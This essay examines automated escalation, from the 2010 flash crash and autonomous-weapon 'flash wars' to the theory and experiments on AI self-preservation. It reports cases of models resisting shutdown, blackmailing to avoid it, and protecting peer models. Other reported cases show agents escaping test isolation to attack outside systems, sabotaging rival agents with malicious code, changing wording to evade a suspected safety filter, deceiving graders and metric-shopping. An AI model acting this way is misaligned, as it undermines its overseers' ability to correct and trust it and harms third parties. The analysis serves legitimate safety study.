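Financial markets provide an example of many automatic rules reacting to each other at high speed. On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices, already down by more than 4 per cent, fell a further 5 to 6 per cent in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary of their findings.

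At 2.32 p.m., a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. In a calm market, this rule keeps a large seller from overwhelming the buyers, because it sells slowly when trading is light.

High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts. These firms' programs trade very rapidly and avoid holding much at once, so they soon began to sell. When too few other buyers appeared, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. All this trading counted as volume, so the company's program sold faster. For example, if every contract it sold changed hands twelve times within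 a minute, its target for the next minute would be 9 per cent of twelve, or 1.08 contracts for each one it had just sold.

The program finished in 20 minutes. The same company had earlier sold a large order by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, says the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. Prices stabilised after the pause and then began to recover, though the company's program was still selling.

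Pauses elsewhere made matters worse. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell individual shares had programs that stopped trading after a sharp price move. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but so many firms withdrew together that some shares had almost no buyers. A few shares sold for a penny, and others for as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60 per cent from those a few minutes earlier.

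However, deliberate manipulation may have contributed to the crash. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation. Encyclopedia.pub reports that the charges included using programs to place deceptive orders, and that he had placed thousands of futures orders just before the crash. Automatic rules respond the same way whether they are triggered deliberately or by accident, which gives people a reason to trigger them on purpose.

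### From flash crash to "flash war"

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now studies military technology at a Washington think tank, fears a military version of a stock market flash crash. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he describes a "flash war", in which accidents among fast automatic weapons could make a conflict escalate beyond anyone's control. Battlefields have nothing like the circuit breakers that halt trading in a falling share.

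The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine two swarms of armed drones close together during a political crisis. Each swarm's software must react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second or risk losing the swarm. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden turn by the other swarm or a malfunction could set off an exchange of fire. Neither side could test for this beforehand, because a test would need both sides' real software.

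Altmann and Sauer contrast automatic escalation with the Cold War, when American and Soviet warning systems several times gave false alarms of nuclear attack. The causes included sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape loaded by mistake. In every case people checked again and held back. They had time because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Automatic weapons built for speed would remove that time.

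This evidence is less reassuring about human judgment than it seems. If officers had acted on one of these false alarms, there might have been nobody left to record it, so the list was always likely to consist of successes. The cases are also clearer evidence for the value of having half an hour to respond than for the value of having a person decide.

Altmann and Sauer also contrast military escalation with the stock market, where an exchange can halt trading because every trader has to use its system and accept its rules. No authority has that power over two hostile states. They limit their claim to cases where both sides have weapons that respond automatically.

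### Hitting back at the wrong party

The guards at least know where a shot came from, but the source of an attack on a computer network is often unclear. That matters if software can retaliate automatically. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, described a secret project called MonsterMind. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, which relies on interviews with Snowden, reports that the software would have watched for the start of foreign cyberattacks and been able to retaliate without human involvement.

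Snowden objected that attackers can disguise where they are. In TheWrap's *Edward Snowden Cradles Flag for Wired Cover, Discusses Secret NSA Program*, he notes that attacks often pass through the computers of innocent third parties. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the American reply might hit a Russian hospital. The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014) adds that the country hit by mistake might retaliate.

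A forger can also exploit restrained rules. Between two guards with a multiple of 0.8, any single incident dies out. But if someone forged a new attack of 10 before every reply, the replies would climb towards 40 and stay there for as long as the forgeries continued, since each guard would be answering 40 from its neighbour and 10 from the forger, and 0.8 times 50 is 40. The forgeries have the same effect as the grievances in Richardson's equations, which keep two countries armed even when their arms race does not escalate without limit.

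### Red lines written into software

The examples so far assume that each response grows gradually with the attack. Governments may instead prefer thresholds, or "red lines", that trigger a fixed response once an opponent crosses them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this could lead to the death of almost everyone. In the scenario, states use millions of drones to defend their borders. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by tightening their defence rules and programming them into the drones. The rules are narrow at first, but they prescribe excessive counterattacks. One violation triggers a response that crosses a more serious line on the other side, which triggers a larger response, and so on. Leaders who want to stop the escalation find it technically difficult to do so, and stopping it makes them look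 weak at home.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a system might give no warning. Suppose the northern guard ignores any force below 10 and answers anything of 10 or more with 30, while the southern guard ignores any force below 25 and answers the rest with 80. An incident of 9 on the northern side of the border has no consequences, but an incident of 10 draws a reply of 30, which draws a reply of 80. Years of incidents no larger than 9 would give neither government any evidence of the danger.

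Critch and Tsimerman present the scenario as a possibility to guard against and give no probability for it. Several things have to go wrong together, including leaders keeping the rules in force while their populations die. They class the scenario as an intentional killing by states because leaders chose rules that were meant to kill some people. Nobody in it intends the final death toll, but the people who wrote the red lines bear some responsibility for it.

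### Machines that pause, and people who misfire

One reply is that engineers can build machines to wait. According to Altmann and Sauer, supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine without fear or an instinct for self-preservation could delay returning fire. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes military circuit breakers, modelled on those in financial markets, that would automatically restrict what AI systems may do once a conflict passed a set intensity.

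People also fire at the wrong targets. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, because they took it for an attacking fighter. A programmed rule to wait for a second sensor reading could still fail, but not through panic. A comparison should therefore be between particular rules and particular crews, given the same time to decide.

A pause also needs no world authority, which answers part of Altmann and Sauer's worry. The table of multiples shows that one cautious side can be enough, since a guard at 0.8 stabilises a neighbour at 1.2. This leaves the cautious side worse off, because the exchange does nine times as much damage before it ends as it would between two cautious guards. The neighbour may also learn to exploit the caution, as a cheat does when its victim forgives more than a third of attacks. The pauses that emptied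 the share market in 2010 also suggest that governments should be careful about copying market safeguards. If every gun on a border stopped firing at the same alarm, an invader could stop them all by setting it off.

Horowitz (2026) argues that the dangers of AI could make decision-makers more cautious about where they use algorithms in early warning and in strikes, though he says there is at best early evidence of how militaries will bring AI into their nuclear systems.

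Competition, however, pushes governments toward faster weapons. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events moved faster than humans could react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. He conceded that a competitor more willing to trust machines might force the country to reconsider. The people who set the delay therefore face an assurance game too. Two governments could both prefer slow guns and still build fast ones, since a slow gun that faces a fast one may never get to fire.

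## The view that machines have nothing of their own to defend

The last of the five views holds that when a fast gun destroys a slow one, the government that bought the slow gun loses something but the gun itself does not, because nothing matters to it. A person who fights in self-defence has one body and fears losing it, whereas a guard machine has no such fear, and a factory can supply it with another body if its owner has kept a copy of its software.

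In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that the drives to survive and to dominate come from evolution, and that AI systems, which did not evolve, will lack those drives unless people build them in. On this account, the two border guards have no quarrel with each other. If they exchange fire, the quarrel is between their governments, which can end it by changing the guards' orders.

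Sceptics also argue that a government that would retaliate for the death of a soldier may not do so for the loss of a machine, because no one has died. Whether they are right depends on how the machine's owners feel about losing it, not on whether the machine cares about surviving.

*The danger of AI in war*, published in The Strategist, draws a gloomier conclusion from the premise that AI has no instinct for self-preservation. It argues that people's desire to survive makes diplomacy possible, and that a machine without that desire may have no reason to come to terms. In the game where fear spread between the guards, a guard whose score ignored its own destruction would have less reason to strike out of fear. But if it had something to gain by attacking, the prospect of a ruinous fight would also deter it less. An enemy can still threaten the guard's owner, so the worry applies mainly where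 no one with something to lose is making the decision.

### Why almost any goal is a reason to keep running

The main argument against the sceptics, as *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates it, is that being disabled stops a system from making progress towards almost any objective, so a system that pursues its objective rationally has a reason to stay on, even if it feels no fear. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put the argument forward in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The robot that resisted losing its battery because it had medicine to deliver was an example.

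Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that agents with very different final goals will find the same few things useful, including staying in operation. He also held that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a highly capable system might have a mundane goal and still have this reason to survive.

The sceptics' point about copies partly answers the argument, since the robot need not resist destruction if another can make the delivery. Suppose the delivery is worth 100 to the robot's score and a copy would complete it 99 times out of 100. The robot's destruction then lowers the expected score by only 1, so it should accept destruction rather than any larger loss.

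Copies do not protect a machine's goal if the owner recalls all of them or changes their purpose. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Bostrom's list of convergent aims, which includes "goal-content integrity", or keeping one's present goals. If an update made every robot deliver paperwork instead of medicine, the loss to the medicine goal would be the full 100. A machine with a thousand copies could therefore be indifferent to losing its own body and still resist retraining by its owner. So the sceptics' case is stronger for machines lost in battle than for machines that their own side wants to alter.

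### A theorem about staying switched on

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that avoiding shutdown serves most goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher Thorstad explains their theorem and disputes what people infer from it.

The theorem concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. As in Saklakov's model, the agent discounts later rewards by *g* per step. Let *R* be the reward in the agent's present state and *V* the largest total it can collect from there on, including *R*. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

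power = ((1 − *g*)/*g*) × the average of (*V* − *R*)

where the average runs over the rewards the agent might turn out to have. Subtracting *R* means that the agent gets no credit for where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the figure finite as *g* approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to do well later, whatever doing well consists of.

States can be compared by the futures each leaves open. If the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of all those open from another, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. An action that leads to the larger set of futures also tends to be the best one, provided the agent cannot reach either set by another route. Shutdown leaves only one future open, so it usually ranks below the alternatives.

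A small invented case shows what "most" means here. A patient guard can shut down for good, or stay on and settle permanently at the road, the river or the fence. The four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the top reward in six of the 24 possible orders, and in the other 18 the guard does better by staying on. If there were 99 posts instead of three, shutdown would have the top reward in only one order in a hundred.

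Thorstad objects that counting orders reveals little about any particular agent. A guard whose rewards rank shutdown first will shut itself down, and the other 18 orders have no effect on it. A defender of the theorem could reply that such a guard arose by luck, since slightly different training could easily have produced another order, but this assumes that training resembles a random shuffle. Developers choose rewards to get work done, and a guard rewarded for guarding gets nothing while it is off. This is Russell's point about coffee, and it is a better reason than the theorem to expect working machines to favour staying on.

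In another objection, Thorstad imagines an engineer who replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the guard has nine such states besides its three posts, a harmless state ranks first in nine of every twelve orderings. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would now choose Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to remove. But if a sensible agent would treat all nine states as much the same as being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

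His remaining objection is that a machine could try to stay on without attacking anyone. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI systems threaten humanity, someone would have to show that they want power enough to accept a catastrophe to get it. Showing that machine self-defence would become violent requires only the weaker claim that an agent would harm someone to avoid being switched off, but the theorem does not establish that either. A machine guard might instead hide, ask for a reprieve or send a copy of itself elsewhere.

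Other philosophers have found the tendency weaker than Omohundro and Bostrom supposed. *The Veto Variable* reports that Dmitri Gallow examined agents with randomly selected desires and found them biased towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave more options open later, but no more likely than not to act to promote their own survival. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. For example, a damaged robot guard might be able to save its gun or its radio, but not both. Each would let it do things that the other would not, so an engineer who knows that the robot seeks power still cannot predict which one it will save.

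### Whether AI models try to preserve themselves

Experiments have now produced some of the behaviour that these arguments concern. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe earlier simulations in which models from several developers used blackmail to avoid shutdown, and say that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in its own models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model in a recent set of tests acted against its users' wishes to protect both itself and other models.

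A model's own task does not easily explain why it would protect another model. Fortune (2026) reports two possible explanations from the researchers, neither of which requires a model to value its own existence. The models may be reproducing a pattern in human writing, where people protect their families and sometimes strangers, or they may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

Researchers also disagree about whether resistance to shutdown is self-preservation. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, reported that some models had interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the instructions were ambiguous, and that the behaviour disappeared in the models they examined once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. Palisade later reported that several models still sometimes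 resisted when explicitly told not to. Ambiguous instructions therefore seem to explain only some of the resistance. In the remaining cases, the models could still be resisting in order to complete the task, as in the coffee argument, rather than because they value staying on.

No one knows how often this would happen outside experiments. Lynch and colleagues warn that researchers in this kind of work look for situations that produce bad behaviour, so the rates they find do not carry over to ordinary use.

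### Agents that accepted their own termination

An incident in July 2026 does not clearly support either side of this argument. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages, of which about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly, and they were looking for a way to deceive the program that would mark their work.

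Some of the agents ran experiments that could end their own runs or ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help what they called the "collective". Other agents recruited them, preferring those with little time left, and sometimes pressured them heavily. One agent with plenty of time left worried that it would forfeit its own chance, then reasoned that it probably had almost no chance already and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and seems to have eventually gone ahead. A third cancelled its experiment because the risk to its own task outweighed the little that the others would learn.

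These agents should have refused if they wanted above all to keep running, and it is hard to see why they hesitated if they had nothing at stake. Their reasoning makes more sense if they valued passing the test. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and ending its run would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The others would gain three expected passes and the agent would lose 0.02, so it should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/150 of its own. An agent with a 90 per cent chance should volunteer only if that value is more than 30 per cent. These figures are invented, but several of the real volunteers did believe that their own tasks were already lost.

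An essay in War on the Rocks also interprets the sacrifices as a means to an end, and finds no reason to attribute loyalty or a fear of death to the agents. Wijk and colleagues did find agents that wrote about altruism and helping their "peers". One researcher said the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents, which might explain this. The investigators also relied heavily on AI tools to read the records and could not check every anecdote themselves.

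The incident counts against the claim that any conflict belongs to a machine's operators. OpenAI set the goal and may well bear the responsibility, but it told the agents to use only one specified weakness in a target program, and no one at the company chose Hugging Face as an enemy. A government whose guard machines behaved like this could end up in a dispute it had not ordered and did not know about. Threatening individual machines might not stop them if each would accept its own loss for the benefit of the rest.

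### When a state loses a machine

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it was in Iranian airspace. President Trump prepared to strike Iranian targets and then called the strikes off. He said he had been told to expect about 150 deaths, which would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said that a crewed American plane had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it. The drone had cost more than $100 million, so its price is unlikely to explain why the loss was bearable. The absence of a crew mattered more, although a president reluctant to start a war may have welcomed it as a reason to hold back.

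The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg examined the same contrast in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), using crisis games played by national security professionals. Those whose side lost a drone tended to respond more mildly than those whose side lost a crewed aircraft. The players had no voters or bereaved families to answer to, so the difference might be larger in a real crisis.

A milder response to each loss can go together with more losses, as another invented example shows. The northern government wants to photograph the southern border. It gains 3 from each flight, but loses 100 if a crewed aircraft is shot down and 10 if a drone is. The southern government gains 4 by shooting an aircraft down but loses 20 if the north retaliates.

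| | Crewed aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of loss at which the north will fly | 3% | 30% |
| Chance that the north retaliates for a loss | 50% | 5% |
| South's expected loss from retaliation | 10 | 1 |
| Does shooting pay the south? | no | yes |

The north will send drones where it would never send a crew, and the south will shoot at them. Shooting down a drone is a tenth as likely to lead to retaliation as shooting down a crewed aircraft, so the total risk falls only if shootdowns become less than ten times as frequent. If the south would have shot down one crewed aircraft per decade by mistake, the north would have retaliated an average of 0.5 times per decade. With five drones shot down per decade, it would retaliate an average of 0.25 times, and with 20, once. The north might also respond more harshly to the twentieth loss than to the first if it wanted the shooting to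 stop.

### Whether cheap machines make war more likely

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (RAND, 2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023 at RAND's graduate school, considers the decision to start a war rather than the reply to a single loss. It models a confrontation between major powers over a third country, in which autonomous weapons could make an attack more likely by improving the chance of success, making war cheaper or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each would be only a marginal incentive. The dissertation also found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for intervention in an imagined scenario, where moral arguments mattered most. This is some evidence against the common fear that voters will approve of any war in which only machines are at risk, though it comes from one scenario in one country.

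In *Blood and robots*, the political scientist Gartzke (2019) expects conflicts to become more frequent but less decisive if robots reduce the human suffering of fighting. In the bargaining theory of war, fighting helps to end a dispute because it shows each side how strong the other is and how much it is willing to suffer. A battle between robots can show strength but shows little about willingness to suffer, because governments buy robots to avoid suffering. The loser may therefore see no reason to give in and can build more robots, which gives the winner a reason to bomb the factories that make them.

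Gartzke also doubts that the violence would stay confined to machines. An army that faces only robots cannot hurt its enemy much by destroying them, because the enemy will replace them. It therefore looks for people to attack. In Somalia in 1993, the deaths of 18 Americans helped persuade President Clinton to withdraw his forces. Gartzke expects weaker opponents of robot armies to turn to terrorism and other attacks on civilians for the same reason. Those unwilling to do so would have to concede, so some places might become peaceful while fighting spread to others. His argument is theoretical, and he points out that no war has ever been fought without human combatants.

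His argument limits what the Iranian case can show. The United States could absorb the loss of one drone because little else depended on it. A government that lost every machine on its border would be left with an undefended border, and it would matter little that no crew had died.

Machines that defend themselves could also remove the restraint that states show when they lose a machine. The Global Hawk shot down in 2019 carried no weapons. If it had fired back and killed the crew of the missile battery, the United States would have killed people to save a machine, and Iran would have had deaths to avenge. Restraint also depended on a president who had hours to think and who distinguished between losing a drone and losing a crew. An automatic gun that responds to every shell with 1.2 times the force will do so whether the shell killed a soldier or broke a camera, unless its designers have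 programmed it to treat the two differently.

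## What AI agents do when their tasks collide

Real AI agents have begun to get in each other's way. Researchers have put them in situations where one agent's work obstructs another's, or where each must choose between attacking and leaving the other alone. The results give some evidence on whether agents treat an obstacle as an attack and how often they fight when they could settle.

### Three agents and one server

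The experiment closest to machine self-defence appears in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Researchers told three copies of one model to convert the same Python program, on a shared computer, into another programming language. Each copy worked from its own separate computer and had a different target language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

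No one had told the agents to compete, but only one of the new versions could end up in use, so an agent that installed its own version undid another's work. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose, though they could have suspected a fault or a colleague with different instructions. They began to sabotage the others while protecting their own work.

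The sabotage grew more aggressive. Agents wrote programs that repeatedly found and shut down rivals' programs, locked rivals out of the shared computer, and planted malicious code that seemed to come from another agent. Some of the code copied itself. One agent running the model Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its version as the TypeScript one so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog program would leave it alone.

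The assumption of hostility was false at first, but it became true once one agent deliberately shut down another's program, giving the victim good evidence of an attack. In Baliga and Sjöström's account of how fear spreads, a few committed attackers must exist before anyone else has reason to strike. This experiment had no committed attackers. All three agents were copies with ordinary instructions, and a wrong guess about motives was enough to start a fight.

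One agent running Mythos Preview considered using force against parties it did not regard as enemies, as a way to end the conflict. It noted that it could cut off their access, that this might harm "real colleagues", and that the alternative might be an endless fight that left the system unusable.

### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. A truce required every agent to agree, whether by standing down or in some other way. In the remaining episodes, the agents never reached a settlement.

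With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. According to the software vendor Hyrax, 61 per cent of the Sonnet 4.6 episodes and 60 per cent of the Opus 4.6 episodes ended by force, though those figures do not appear in Anthropic's text. Most fights between copies of Opus 4.8 or of either Mythos model ended within two hours.

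Truces usually began when an agent worked out that the others had conflicting instructions. The agents then left each other notes in shared files, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had "behaved badly".

The 98 per cent figure describes only how the fights ended, so it is not a rate of peaceful behaviour. In some episodes, a Mythos agent negotiated only after it had locked the others out and then restored their access. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly and do not necessarily coordinate better.

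None of these agents had weapons, but this order of events matters for machines that do. An agent can undo a lockout by giving the others their passwords back, whereas a border guard that destroyed its neighbour could not undo that after working out that the neighbour had only been following a deer.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute with a contest. Each entered its own version of the program, and the best performer won control of the software. This is close to the simulated war that bargaining theorists suggest as a substitute for a real one. But the agents then bargained over which test to use. The Rust agent judged that Rust would probably win on performance. It looked for measures that would favour its own language but seem neutral to the others, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping".

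The Go and TypeScript agents lost the lottery and handed over the software, although nothing forced them to and it meant giving up what their own users had asked for. This is a better outcome than bargaining theory predicts, since the loser of a lottery over a prize that can't be divided usually has reason to keep fighting. Perhaps the agents valued keeping an agreement, or expected to lose if they resumed fighting.

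When agents could divide their work, some avoided conflict by keeping apart. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files and proposed hundreds of changes, but abandoned many of them because they clashed. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files heavily and still had most of their changes accepted. The conversion task may have led to fights partly because the agents could not divide up a single server program in a single language.

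### A fight nobody planned

Anthropic engineered the collision between the three agents, so the experiment cannot show how often such collisions happen in ordinary work. But the company had already seen one happen by accident, which it described in the system card for Mythos 5, a technical report published in June 2026. The agents were meant to be solving mathematics problems, but the software that launched them sometimes put several in the same working directory by mistake, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call an outside service.

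Many of these agents shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, though no one had asked them to. They ran programs under disguised names, launched decoys and wrote scripts to shut down duplicates. This behaviour meets the definition of machine self-defence used here.

Some of the agents also misidentified their attacker. They wrongly concluded that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden keywords and shutting them down, so they changed their vocabulary to get past it. This kind of error can turn a conflict between machines into a conflict with people, because an agent that blames its overseers for a rival's attack will try to evade them.

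Anthropic found only one such fight in the internal traffic it monitored, and called the behaviour very rare. But rarity inside one company is limited reassurance about settings where agents with different owners routinely share a resource. The incident also suggests that the 98 per cent figure is less general than it looked, because it involved the same model and Anthropic mentions no truce.

Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a blog post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers could make fights between AI agents more likely by training them with stronger and stronger rewards for completing tasks. Small mistakes in how people set up the work could then lead to surprising conflicts, even among agents meant to cooperate.

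Anderson describes how Claude behaved in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses. Claude lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic blamed the combination of that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8. If the training in resistance was partly responsible, this is a small-scale security dilemma, because making an agent harder to exploit also made it more dangerous to others. Anderson adds that developers hardly ever publish tests of how their models behave in groups.

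ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* compares Anthropic's experiment with similar findings that the security company Dreadnode presented at the Black Hat conference in 2026. Dreadnode found that models may change code to defeat competing systems if nobody properly restricts their permissions.

### Attack or do nothing

Anthropic's agents could do almost anything on the shared computer, which makes their motives hard to separate. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) gave AI models a much simpler choice. In each period of a game, two copies of a model independently chose to attack or do nothing. If either attacked, the game ended after that period, and Chupilkin counted it as a war. If neither did, the game continued, up to a limit of ten periods. The models were told only that the number of periods was unknown.

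Chupilkin then varied the game in three ways. He added a third agent, told two agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or let two agents send public messages. With four models and 20 games for each combination, he ran 320 games. The table gives the percentage that ended in war.

| | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents, known end | Two agents, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
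| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four models | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

The prompt ranked the outcomes for each agent without giving numbers. The best was to attack while the other did nothing, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, and the worst was to do nothing while the other attacked. This is the order of a prisoner's dilemma, so the war rates reflect the temptation to attack as well as the fear of being attacked. GPT-5 often gave both reasons, saying that attacking would bring the best outcome against a peaceful opponent and avoid the worst against a hostile one.

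In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before either agent had seen the other do anything, so those wars were not responses to provocation. The models differed greatly in how they treated a stranger. Under the same rules, two copies of GPT-5 nearly always went to war and two copies of Sonnet never did. Sonnet's stated reason was that an attack would give up a long run of peaceful periods for a single gain.

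Agents that knew the game would end after the tenth period lost that reason for restraint. In the tenth period there is no future cooperation to protect, so each agent does better by attacking. Both agents can foresee this, so they have no cooperation to protect in the ninth period either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. All 80 games with a known end became wars, 60 of them in the first period. The other games were also limited to ten periods, so the only difference was what the agents knew.

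The effect of a third agent is harder to interpret, because adding an agent makes it more likely that at least one attacks, even if each is no more likely to attack than before. GPT-5 Mini avoided war in a quarter of its two-agent games. If its copies chose independently, each refrained from attacking half the time, and three copies would all refrain only one time in eight. That alone would raise the war rate from 75 to 87.5 per cent. The same calculation for all four models predicts war in about 71 per cent of three-agent games, compared with the 81.3 per cent that Chupilkin observed. Most of the difference comes from Sonnet, which had no wars with two agents but six in 20 games with three.

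Allowing messages lowered the war rate from 65 to 42.5 per cent. The prospect of talking seems to have made agents more willing to open peacefully. What the messages said probably doesn't explain the drop, because an agent could read the other's first message only in the second period, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version had begun by then. Chupilkin credits signalling and reciprocity, and the agents did use messages for both. Some GPT-5 agents proposed that anyone who meant to attack should announce it one period in advance. But even in the basic version, which had no messages, only one of the 29 games that got through the first period without a war later turned into one.

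Messages can also be used to deceive agents, and some models are poor at noticing it. In another test, Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. No one told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could have spotted the liar by comparing overlapping reports. As the lying became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. An agent that accepts most reports as true would be easy to trick into lowering its defences before an attack or turning against a harmless neighbour.

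### How alike copies are

In most of these experiments, an agent faced copies of itself. Anthropic found that copies often do the same thing even when they have a huge range of options. When 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Several agents that could write anything called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

If one copy of a model makes a mistake, many others are likely to make it too. In one experiment, agents had to share a computer system of limited capacity. With no other means to coordinate, they all flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Anderson concludes that the software monitoring a group of agents should always run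 on a different model from the agents, ideally one from a different family.

Similarity can also help rivals avoid a fight. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and one pointed out that a price war would only cut everyone's profits. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

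In Chupilkin's 80 basic games, copies of the same model shared a tendency to attack, but one copy's choice did not reveal what the other would do in that game. One copy attacked while the other did nothing in 25 games, and both attacked in 27. Given each model's war rate, copies that chose independently would have produced about 26 of each.

This weakens the hope that two guards running the same software would hold fire because each could count on the other to do the same. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt can give different answers. In those 25 games, an agent that held fire because it expected its copy to do so would have been attacked. Chupilkin's prompt did not tell the agents they were facing copies, and knowing this might have changed their choices.

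### Fear without temptation

An assurance game gives a better test of fear, because no one gains by attacking a peaceful partner. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes this game in a much larger set, built from a catalogue of about 1,600 AI risks kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 risks that involved several parties making strategic choices, matched them to simple games and wrote a story for each match. After filtering, 1,535 stories remained.

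In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous strike drones or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment. Fifteen models each played both sides of every story, and the two choices together produced the largest combined payoff in 61 per cent of cases. The table shows this percentage for each game, with three of the models for comparison.

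| Game | Stories | What makes it difficult | All 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | the selfish choice always pays | 47% | 98% | 59% | 18% |
| Chicken | 379 | each wants the other to yield | 77% | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| Assurance game | 317 | cooperation pays only if the other cooperates | 57% | 70% | 31% | 85% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | both want to match but prefer different options | 47% | 68% | 40% | 57% |
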